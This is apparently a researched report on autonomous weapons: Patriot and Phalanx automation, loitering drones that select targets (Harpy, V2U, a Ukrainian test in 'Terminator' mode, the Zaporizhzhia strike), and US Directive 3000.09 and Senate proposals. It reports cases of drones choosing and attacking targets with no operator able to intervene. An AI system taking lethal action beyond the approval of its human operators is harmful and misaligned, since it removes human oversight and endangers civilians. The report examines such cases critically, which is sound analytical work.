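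Operators can step in only if they are paying attention. The general who asked for the Patriot study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley attributes part of the 2003 failures to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Experiments had already demonstrated this bias. An operator near an airport might see hundreds of harmless drones before a dangerous one, and would also need to know which drones had permission to be there.

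Automatic defence can still be right for some bases. Hawley supports it against large missile attacks, and warns that a defence can also fail because operators trust the system too little. A base could reasonably require a person to approve fire on single drones, and allow automatic fire only during a large attack, with nearby airspace closed. But someone would have to switch the mode at the right time, and the F/A-18 was shot down because an officer lost track of which mode his batteries were in.

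### The memorandum of September 2026

Machine learning can help counter-drone weapons tell a drone from a bird in camera images or radar returns. Like Maven's detectors, it will sometimes raise false alarms. An operator who must approve each shot can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, but a weapon that fires automatically will shoot in response to it.

The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, a 2026 memorandum, puts counter-drone weapons and software for autonomy and AI under one manager. This makes them easier to combine, but it isn't evidence that any weapon already fires on an AI system's judgement.

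Part of the pressure to move faster comes from failures to act. An inspector general found that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left important bases exposed to drones, according to Air University's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery*. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals for counter-drone equipment. The memorandum does not change the rules on operational use, according to ExecutiveGov, so a weapon that needs an operator's approval to fire still needs it.

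A U.S. military directive is meant to get counter-drone weapons to operators sooner. Lawyers should finish a weapon's legal review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that approval to connect a tested system to military networks should take days or weeks instead of months.

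Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. The corrections mostly concern which lawyer handles the reviews, and completed reviews now go through the legal adviser of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The corrected memorandum also instructs officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". This makes sense if reviewers have been ignoring the danger of leaving a base undefended, but it also gives them a reason to approve, since they have to explain a refusal in writing.

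The Patriot cases suggest a need for care in how systems share information and how crews are trained. Batteries that couldn't share information were part of the problem in 2003, and in June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general was still examining whether American counter-drone systems work together, according to the Department of War's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). Training was also a weakness. Under the memorandum, delivering a weapon counts as a success only if people have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely. But the memorandum sets deadlines for the reviews, and training good crews may take longer than a legal review.

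The limit on repeated safety reviews may be harder to apply to machine learning than to fixed rules. If engineers raise the minimum speed in a rule, a reviewer can see which targets the change affects. If they retrain a detector on new images, it may recognise more drones but also start mistaking a local bird species for them. Reviewers can't see that in the code, so they would have to test the detector again, preferably near the base where it will be used.

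## Weapons that choose their target after launch

Phalanx and Patriot fire at incoming objects, and their crews can usually stop the firing. Other weapons fly out to search an area, and their operators may be unable to see what they have found or call them back. The best-known early example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that has been used to hunt enemy radars since the early 1990s. Its users choose where it searches and which kinds of radar it attacks, but the drone selects the particular radar. According to Just Security, the Harpy is arguably an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition.

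### Recognising a radar and recognising a truck

A radar has to transmit to work, and the frequency and rhythm of its pulses show roughly what model it is. Engineers can store the patterns of enemy air-defence radars and have the drone attack only a transmitter that matches. The ICRC calls this kind of stored description a "target profile", according to Outlook India.

Very little else on a battlefield transmits a signal like a radar's, so the weapon is unlikely to mistake a school bus or milk tanker for its target. The most likely mistakes are attacking a friendly or neutral radar of the same model, or a decoy that transmits the right pattern. But a radar beside a hospital transmits the same pulses as one in a desert, so the people who choose the search area have to consider the harm to civilians before launch.

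Recognising a vehicle by camera is much less reliable. Suppose drones search an area with 20 military trucks and 500 civilian vehicles, using a detector that flags 95 percent of the trucks and 1 percent of the civilian vehicles. If the drones attack everything it flags, they will hit 19 trucks and five civilian vehicles, so about one attack in five will hit a civilian vehicle. With only ten civilian vehicles in the area, the drones would probably hit none, so the choice of area matters as much as the quality of the detector.

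Recognising people is even harder. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* gives "military truck" and "person" as examples of categories developers train these systems to recognise. A soldier who is shooting, one who is surrendering and a farmer all fit "person", but the law of war allows an attack only on the first.

### Why jamming leads to onboard targeting

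The operator of a small attack drone usually watches its video and steers it by radio. The link tends to break near the target, where the drone is closest to the enemy's jammers and so low that hills and buildings block the signal. A drone that flies at 30 metres per second and loses contact 600 metres from its target has 20 seconds of flight left with nobody steering. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour travels more than 300 metres in that time, so a drone that flew straight on would miss it.

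Onboard software can replace the operator in three ways, of which navigation is the most limited. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones that recognise landmarks such as crossroads to correct their position, then return home or fly on until satellite navigation works again. This software helps a drone reach a place but doesn't choose a target there.

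Tracking turns the drone into a homing weapon that follows a truck the operator has marked. Danylo Polozhukhno, a major in a Ukrainian drone unit, said that drones can lock onto and follow a target in the last metres but that a person gives the final command, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*. With the new Ukrainian interceptors that chase incoming attack drones, an operator also selects the target and orders the attack, and software does most of the rest.

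When a drone searches for targets itself, it steers towards whatever its detector flags, without an operator marking a target first. Until recently, both armies used machine vision on a large scale only to follow targets an operator had already chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.

One camera and one small computer can do all three jobs, so the parts found in a wreck don't reliably show which one the drone was doing. Tracking can also turn into search. If the truck being tracked disappears behind trees for three seconds, it may come out 50 metres further on, and another truck may be closer to where the software lost it. A cautious designer would make the drone break off, but one who cares more about hits would let it take the best match, and it might then attack a truck that no operator saw.

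Moving these jobs onto the drone reduces the number of people needed as well as the risk from jamming. An operator can also avoid jamming by steering through a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits the drone's range and each drone still needs a pilot. RBC-Ukraine reports that a planned Ukrainian air-defence battery called ALITA would need two people for 64 interceptors, although an operator would still give the final command for each attack.

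### Kargu-2 in Libya and Russia's V2U

The first widely discussed case came from the civil war in Libya. A 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council described the possible use of autonomous weapons there, including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone used by government forces. According to Just Security, the drones identified and attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that the drone acted autonomously and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes.

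A missing data link could mean that an operator marked a truck before the link dropped, or that the drone searched for one by itself. Telling which happened would take video, flight records or testimony from the people who launched it. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, nobody confirmed a death from such an attack. The case is weak evidence that a weapon chose its own target, though it did a lot to start the debate about whether one had.

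More physical evidence exists about the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. According to TechSpot, its computer is an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial module for robots and computer vision, mounted on a Chinese-made circuit board.

The V2U could carry its computer module for navigation alone. Ukrainian intelligence found that the drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, probably because jamming has made satellite navigation unreliable. An analyst quoted by the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media described the V2U's machine vision as a tool for the final approach, much like the homing head of a missile. The wrecks are good evidence that the V2U can process camera images without a communications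 link. But the claim that it picks its own targets rests mainly on the judgement of Ukraine, Russia's enemy, and there is little public detail about any particular attack in which it did so.

A Ukrainian general made similar claims about the MS001, another Russian drone with the same module. He said it could identify targets and choose the most important. But its wreckage contained a radio modem, so someone may have been able to monitor the drone.

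### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked five Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb, according to CIMSEC's *Drones/Unmanned*, a collection of articles from a maritime-security centre. The operators picked the target groups, but according to Just Security, each drone could identify and prioritise targets with its own camera if it lost the signal.

If an operator marked a row of bombers and the software chose which to hit, it chose only among aircraft that a person had already picked. Air bases suit this arrangement because parked bombers don't move, have a distinctive shape, and are clearly military. Choosing targets on a motorway would be much harder for the same software.

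There is fairly good evidence that people chose the groups. It is less clear how much the software decided, because Just Security describes what the drones could do after losing contact but doesn't report how many lost it. If most stayed in contact until the last seconds, operators may have chosen nearly every aircraft themselves.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

The clearest claim that people let a weapon choose its own target concerns a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. New Scientist published the claim on 10 June 2026, in an article that appears on the Oxford Internet Institute's website as *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who described the test at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy.

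In his account, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they attacked whatever their software recognised in a set area. The operators received no video and couldn't intervene. Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Piloted drones sent to check afterwards found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

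Nobody recorded the attack, so the deaths are inferred from what the piloted drones' cameras showed later. Artillery and other drones kill people on that front all the time and could have killed these soldiers. Pictures of the same soldiers alive just before the test would make the inference much stronger. The finds account for only about three targets, so it is also unclear what happened to the rest of the ten drones. They may have crashed, found nothing, or hit something that nobody went to look for.

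Kokhanovskyy works in an industry that benefits when its drones sound capable. However, he described something Ukraine officially says it doesn't do, and he called it a single experiment rather than advertising a finished weapon. His claim is plausible, but it comes from one insider, and neither Kyiv nor any independent source has confirmed it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that attacks without a data link may leave no video or operator logs, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny.

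Ukraine's position may also be changing. Its defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, but Kokhanovskyy said officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the rule. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has since said Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. There are no reports of deaths from those tests. The prohibition may apply only to routine use and allow experiments, which would make it weaker than it sounds.

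### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. In August the New York Times reported that AI had guided it. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators told the newspaper that people had sent the drone to the station and its software was then supposed to pick the exact target, probably the propane tanks.

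Their case rests on several findings. The drone, a cheap mass-produced Molniya, flew in a group of about six that gave off no radio signals. Investigators who examined this drone and others found cameras and Jetson Orin modules but no antennas for contact with an operator. The module's unencrypted memory contained terrain pictures and code that, according to the experts, showed which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack.

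The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have steered it by radio at the end. But Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without an antenna could simply be following a programmed route. The terrain pictures show how it could find its way. The code is the most important evidence because only it bears directly on the choice of target, but outsiders have to rely on the experts' description of it.

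Even the code shows only what the software was able to do. To establish what it did on 6 July, investigators would need a flight record showing when the software detected a tank, how strong the match was, and whether the drone then changed course. No such record is public. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get around a neighbouring building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The place where it exploded therefore gives little indication of whether it was steering towards a tank it had recognised or still flying to stored coordinates.

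The newspaper's reporters photographed the modules inside two other drones, which had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the hardware was its own. It said it doesn't sell the module in Russia but can't track what resellers do with it. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article, so the link between that drone and the photographed ones depends on Ukrainian officials' account. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target.

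There is strong evidence that Russia is testing drones that recognise objects and have no link to an operator. Ukrainians had found similar wrecks before 6 July, and they say the tests around Zaporizhzhia began in May. The fatal drone was probably one of them. It is not known whether its software had chosen a target before it hit the wall. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind, but Rzeczpospolita reports that she said this would be true only if the findings were confirmed.

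The strike is also a poor test of whether software can tell soldiers from civilians. If the Ukrainian account is right, someone had trained the detector to attack propane tanks and sent it to a petrol station, so it didn't mistake a civilian object for a military one. The collision with the building may have been a navigation failure. A human pilot with the same orders might have reached the tanks and killed more people.

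### How far "selected by an operator" can stretch

In *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, Ayeza Areej sees the Ukrainian test and the Zaporizhzhia strike as signs that people are "already relinquishing parts of the targeting process to machines". That seems right if both accounts are true, but people gave up quite different parts in the two cases.

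| Weapon | What people chose | What software may have chosen | Evidence that software chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Search area, types of radar | The particular radar | Strong, since this is how it works |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Unclear | Convoys, fighters | Weak and disputed |
| V2U | Probably a route or area | The object to attack | Good for onboard vision, thin for any one attack |
| Spiderweb | Groups of targets at air bases | Which aircraft to hit | Fair for the ability, little for its use |
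| Ten quadcopters | Search area | Soldiers, a truck | One insider, no video |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | The petrol station | A propane tank | Code described by experts, no flight record |

A practical test of who selected the target is what the weapon does if the expected object isn't there. If a drone sent after a particular launcher finds an empty field, it may break off, in which case a person selected the target, or look for another launcher, in which case the software does the selecting. A Harpy that finds one radar switched off can attack another. The ten quadcopters were given only an area, with no expected object. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, no operator selected or approved their targets in any ordinary sense.

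Spiderweb fits a wider meaning of the phrase much better, because the operators had real aircraft in front of them and left at most the choice among them to software. The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify. If the petrol station was the target, the tank was only the aim point, and guided missiles have long been able to pick an aim point on a target that someone else chose. But if the software would have attacked a propane tank at the next station, it was choosing targets. Engineers with access to the code might be able to determine which is true, and their answer would be stronger evidence than the missing antenna.

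Supporters of the wider meaning can point to artillery. An officer who orders shells onto a line of trees doesn't approve each soldier hidden there as a target either, and a drone that attacks only recognised vehicles may do less damage than a barrage. This argument is serious where the search area is small and empty of civilians, but it weakens as the area grows. The officer knows where the shells should land and can judge what is nearby. A searching drone explodes wherever it finds a target, so nobody can weigh the harm in advance except by assuming the worst for the whole area.

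### Project Whiplash

The United States has at least one project that could raise the same question at sea. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Katrina Manson described a secret programme to turn jet skis into autonomous weapons. Just Security calls it Project Whiplash and lists it among reported projects still in development that could eventually produce fully autonomous weapons. Just Security knew of no report that American forces had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon.

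As of early December 2026, there was no public confirmation that the armed forces had fielded the jet skis or allowed one to choose a target. "Autonomous" may refer only to steering. An armed jet ski that was free to search for a new target might select a different vessel within seconds if spray on the lens made it lose the one it was following.

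## What United States policy requires before a weapon may select targets

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires tests, a design that leaves room for human judgment and, for most weapons that select their own targets, the approval of senior officials at two stages. Contrary to what many people believe, the directive does not require a human in the loop for every attack, and US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

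The directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The Secretary of Defense can change it without a vote in Congress, but must notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain the reasons.

### How the directive classifies weapons

United States policy classifies weapons by who selects the targets, not by how advanced the software is. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons count as autonomous, so a Patriot in automatic mode is autonomous even while a soldier supervises it.

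A weapon is operator-supervised only if its operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A stop button doesn't meet this requirement if they learn of a mistake only after the missile has hit.

A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find possible targets, point them out, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The class also includes missiles that start searching for their target only after launch. Crews must use these missiles in ways that maximize the likelihood that the sensor will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. A missile fired at the launcher therefore counts as semi-autonomous even if there is a small chance that it will hit a milk tanker that has just driven into view. The directive doesn't specify how small that chance must be.

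Classification also depends on intent, because a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" selected targets. Anduril's Altius drones could qualify even if they are technically able to do more. But a weapon that also has an intended autonomous mode generally needs the senior approvals, and commanders must get approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that requires it. The directive doesn't make a drone's permission requirement any harder to remove on the planning screen, but a crew that removed it and sent the drone to hunt for targets would be breaking policy unless senior officials had approved that use.

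### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

Designers of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. They don't have to judge each target. An officer who sends a drone to search twenty square kilometres for launchers might meet the standard by choosing an empty area and a short time limit, without seeing the launcher that the drone attacks.

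The people who authorise or operate a weapon must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The controls must show trained operators what the system is doing, which actions they need to take and which the system will perform. Such controls might have prevented the shooting down of the F/A-18 in 2003, when an officer ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that they would then fire by themselves.

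The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A 2018 US government white paper defended leaving the word undefined, calling it "a flexible term" because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A ship's crew with 15 seconds to stop a missile can't examine it as carefully as an officer with ten minutes can examine a launcher, so a rule that required the officer's level of care everywhere could leave the ship undefended.

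Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and other critics consider the standard too vague to constrain anyone. Just Security notes that it has no formal or agreed definition, and that in 2016 US diplomats described the vagueness as deliberate. If an operator supervising 100 drones has six seconds for each target, a designer can't tell from the word "appropriate" whether that is enough. But Just Security considers "meaningful human control", the standard that many campaigners prefer, just as ambiguous.

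The critics seem right about the phrase, but the rest of the directive is more specific. It names the officials who must approve a weapon and lists what they must check. It is harder for outsiders to find out how strictly those officials apply it. Senior officials haven't publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons, so the public can't see how many they have approved or rejected. Congress should know more, because a law requires the Secretary of Defense to report to it on such approvals and deployments every year through 2029.

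### What testers have to show

The testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. Testers have to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the area and time that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request an operator's input before continuing.

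For weapons with AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data, as Maven's engineers did when their models failed to recognise damaged Russian tanks. Later changes need new tests to show that they haven't weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service interprets this to include changes from machine learning. A retrained detector should therefore be retested even if the code that fires the weapon hasn't changed.

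The directive requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and assigns one of the Pentagon's under secretaries to set minimum thresholds for reliability, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate itself. In the example of drones searching among 20 military trucks and 500 civilian vehicles, about one attack in five hit a civilian vehicle. A reviewer would presumably reject such a weapon, but would have to rely on the law of war and personal judgment to do so.

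### Senior approvals, exemptions and the waiver

Three officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before a weapon goes into operational use, they review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

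At the first review, the officials examine the weapon's design and the plans for testing it. They check whether the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within a limited area and time, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. Lawyers must already have completed a preliminary review. By the second review, the developers must have completed work that includes realistic tests, adequate training for operators and proof that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. They also need a completed legal review and a system for detecting when changes in the weapon's surroundings or data could make it fail.

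An approval covers only weapons and uses close to what the officials reviewed. If engineers substantially change the algorithms, or commanders want to use the weapon against substantially different targets or in a substantially different environment, the weapon has to go through both reviews again. Approval to hunt launchers in a desert probably wouldn't cover a jungle, where some of Maven's models did much worse. But somebody has to decide what counts as substantial, and the managers of a program that is behind schedule have a reason to call its changes minor.

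The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

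The two exemptions for defensive weapons apply only if the weapon selects equipment as its target, though that equipment can have people in it, as the F/A-18 did. An autonomous weapon that selects people needs the senior approvals unless it gets a waiver.

The table applies these rules to some examples.

| Weapon and use | Class | Senior approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a launcher that an officer selected | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
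| Phalanx defending its own ship against missiles | Operator-supervised | Not needed |
| Supervised gun that picks out soldiers near a base | Operator-supervised | Needed at both stages |
| Drone that searches an area for any launcher | Autonomous | Needed at both stages |
| Jammer that automatically disrupts nearby drones | Autonomous, non-lethal | Not needed |
| Program that recommends a missile battery | Not a weapon system | Directive doesn't apply |

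If there is an urgent military need, any of the senior reviewers may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. A waiver removes the need for senior approval, but the separate requirements to test the weapon and review its legality still apply. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

### May a swarm hunt a formation that has scattered?

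In the case Just Security describes, the drone swarm's target was "a particular formation of enemy tanks", which is one of the directive's examples of a specific target group. The tanks scattered before the drones arrived. Suppose there were ten tanks in the formation.

If a reconnaissance drone has tracked all ten tanks since the commander chose them, the swarm can attack them one by one and remain semi-autonomous, because they are the same tanks the commander chose. A homing missile may likewise follow a selected tank that moves.

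If the drones have lost track of their targets, they can recognise only tanks of the right model. The directive's definition of a target group explicitly excludes a general class of targets and even a specific type, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft". A swarm that attacks every tank of that model it finds is therefore choosing its own targets, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Just Security complains that the Pentagon doesn't clearly define how narrow a target group has to be, and suggests that the examples could exclude broad categories such as "any armored vehicle", but the directive's explicit exclusion is clearer than that.

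Suppose the ten tanks have scattered into an area with five tanks of the same model from another enemy unit. If the drones can't tell them apart, a third of the tanks they find will be tanks nobody selected, so ten drones that each destroy a different tank would hit three or four of those on average. When the formation was still together in its field, with no other tanks nearby, the expected number was close to zero.

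Restricting the search area would limit the harm, but "any tank of this model" still wouldn't identify a particular formation. The directive requires a weapon to stay within the commander's limits on area and time. It separately requires that a semi-autonomous weapon also attack only what an operator selected.

The commander selected the formation, so its tanks remain selected wherever they go, but the drones still have to work out which tanks those are. The swarm may therefore hunt the scattered tanks as a semi-autonomous weapon only while it can identify them as the ones the commander chose. Otherwise it must break off or ask an operator to select targets again, unless senior officials have approved it as an autonomous weapon.

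### Weapons that lose their link

The 2012 version of the directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves if they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 version has no separate rule for lost contact, but its other provisions have much the same effect.

A semi-autonomous drone that loses its link may continue towards the truck its operator selected, but it may not switch to one that nobody selected. If it can't complete the attack within the commander's limits, it has to stop or ask for instructions, and without a link it can only stop. The directive lists jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure that designers have to plan for.

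This matters for a drone whose tracking software loses a truck behind trees and then takes the best match. A designer who wants the drone to count as semi-autonomous should make it break off the attack unless it can recognise the original truck. If developers intend a drone to search for new targets whenever it is jammed, it has an autonomous mode and needs the senior approvals, even if an operator steers it for the rest of the flight.

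### Software that only recommends

The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions an operator guides by hand. It also doesn't cover autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and the Maven Smart System is probably one of these when it only gives advice. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system roughly as one or more weapons together with everything they need to operate. A missile battery can fire without Maven's ranked list, so the list is hard to describe as part of the weapon system.

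That changes as a force connects the software more closely to the battery. If one tap by an officer makes the software aim and fire, the software is arguably part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, so the testing rules would apply but not the senior reviews. If the force also removed the officer's approval, the software and battery together would be an autonomous weapon and need both reviews.

Testing every map and database as strictly as a missile would delay useful tools without making anyone much safer. That argument is weaker for software that ranks hundreds of targets a day, because one bad rule in it could affect more attacks than a fault in a single loitering munition. Yet the munition has to meet the stricter requirements. Just Security similarly criticizes the definitions for concentrating on the weapon itself while AI is increasingly involved in the steps before and after it fires.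 The company Scale AI, for example, promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan and carry out multi-step tasks. It isn't clear where those systems would fit in the directive.

Recommendation software still has to comply with the Pentagon's general principles for AI, but these are less binding than the rules for weapons. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of "responsible AI", including testing and continuous monitoring. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, said the memo "is not a department instruction" in effect, only guidance the department has indicated people should follow.

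Her office asked officials from ten AI projects how they apply the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects included software for identifying targets and supporting tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. The ten were among more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, so the results don't show how common the problem is. But the office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, which would make it difficult to help 300 projects.

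### The revision due in September 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement by the American privacy group EPIC, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. By early December, no revised directive had appeared in public, and no news outlet had reported that the Pentagon had issued one.

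The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without publishing it. If it met the deadline, the defence committees should have received notice by early October, but that notice doesn't have to be public. The 2023 version remains the latest public one, and American forces may already be working under different rules.

The memorandum includes few details about the new version of the directive. The Pentagon has to review the directive every year, and the update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The White House also wants military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A weapon would meet that definition if an operator could watch it and stop it, even without approving each attack. The memorandum neither abolishes the senior reviews nor requires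 the Pentagon to keep them.

A separate revision of targeting doctrine suggests that military planners expect more autonomy. The Pentagon approved it in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV. A new chapter describes a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges serious moral and legal problems.

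A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may be true of current practice, especially if "AI" excludes the fixed rules in Patriot and Phalanx. But the directive doesn't require this practice, and the doctrine's chapter on the future anticipates a different one.

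### The Senate's proposed rules

Congress could make some of these requirements law, so that a defence secretary could no longer remove them alone. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

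The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system must give them adequate data to monitor it, and it must record the data and logic it used to select targets. The draft would also write the existing review process into law and create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate provision bars AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

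These requirements would answer part of the complaint about vagueness. The records could be especially useful. If the drone that crashed near the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had preserved one, investigators might know whether its software had chosen a propane tank before the crash. The requirement for intervention could be hard to meet for weapons that search for targets without a link to an operator, since nobody can take control of a drone they can't reach. Unless the final text makes an exception, it could be stricter than the directive for those weapons.

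The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to make sure the systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, so the office might have to test more weapons with far fewer staff.

Most of the text comes from a bill that two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on 8 June. The committee also took substantial portions from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, both Democrats. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals, including Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted the framework as part of the draft, which suggests some support in both parties.

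The whole act has since stalled. The committee approved it by 18 votes to 9, but a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July. The House passed its own version eight days later by 216 votes to 212. As of 17 November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It isn't clear whether the compromise will keep the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons.

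If Congress doesn't pass a final act before 3 January 2027, both versions expire. The framework could still survive, because Democrats won the Senate in November and Reed is in line to lead the committee.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While Congress negotiates, the Pentagon is preparing a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to get drones and robots into use faster. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The command would have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a military service. Owen West, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt, the temporary organisation setting it up.

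An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the Autonomous Warfare Command to become initially operational (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

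The command is still a proposal. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but its commander would need Senate confirmation, and its special budget and buying powers may need new legislation. The Senate's draft defence act would authorise a similar command with more limited buying powers. It would also have authority over operational testing, so the organisation responsible for getting drones into service quickly could help decide whether they are ready.

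Nothing announced so far changes who must approve an autonomous weapon. An Army order of 1 October calls for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. If those weapons select their own targets and no exemption applies, they will need both senior reviews, or a waiver, before then.

Hegseth also wants to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. The directive requires the second senior review before "fielding", which it defines as operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". An attack on a real enemy is operational use in any ordinary sense, even if the drone is a prototype and engineers are collecting data. But officials could call the attack an experiment and try to argue that the second review can wait until afterwards.

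## Whether human approval amounts to human control

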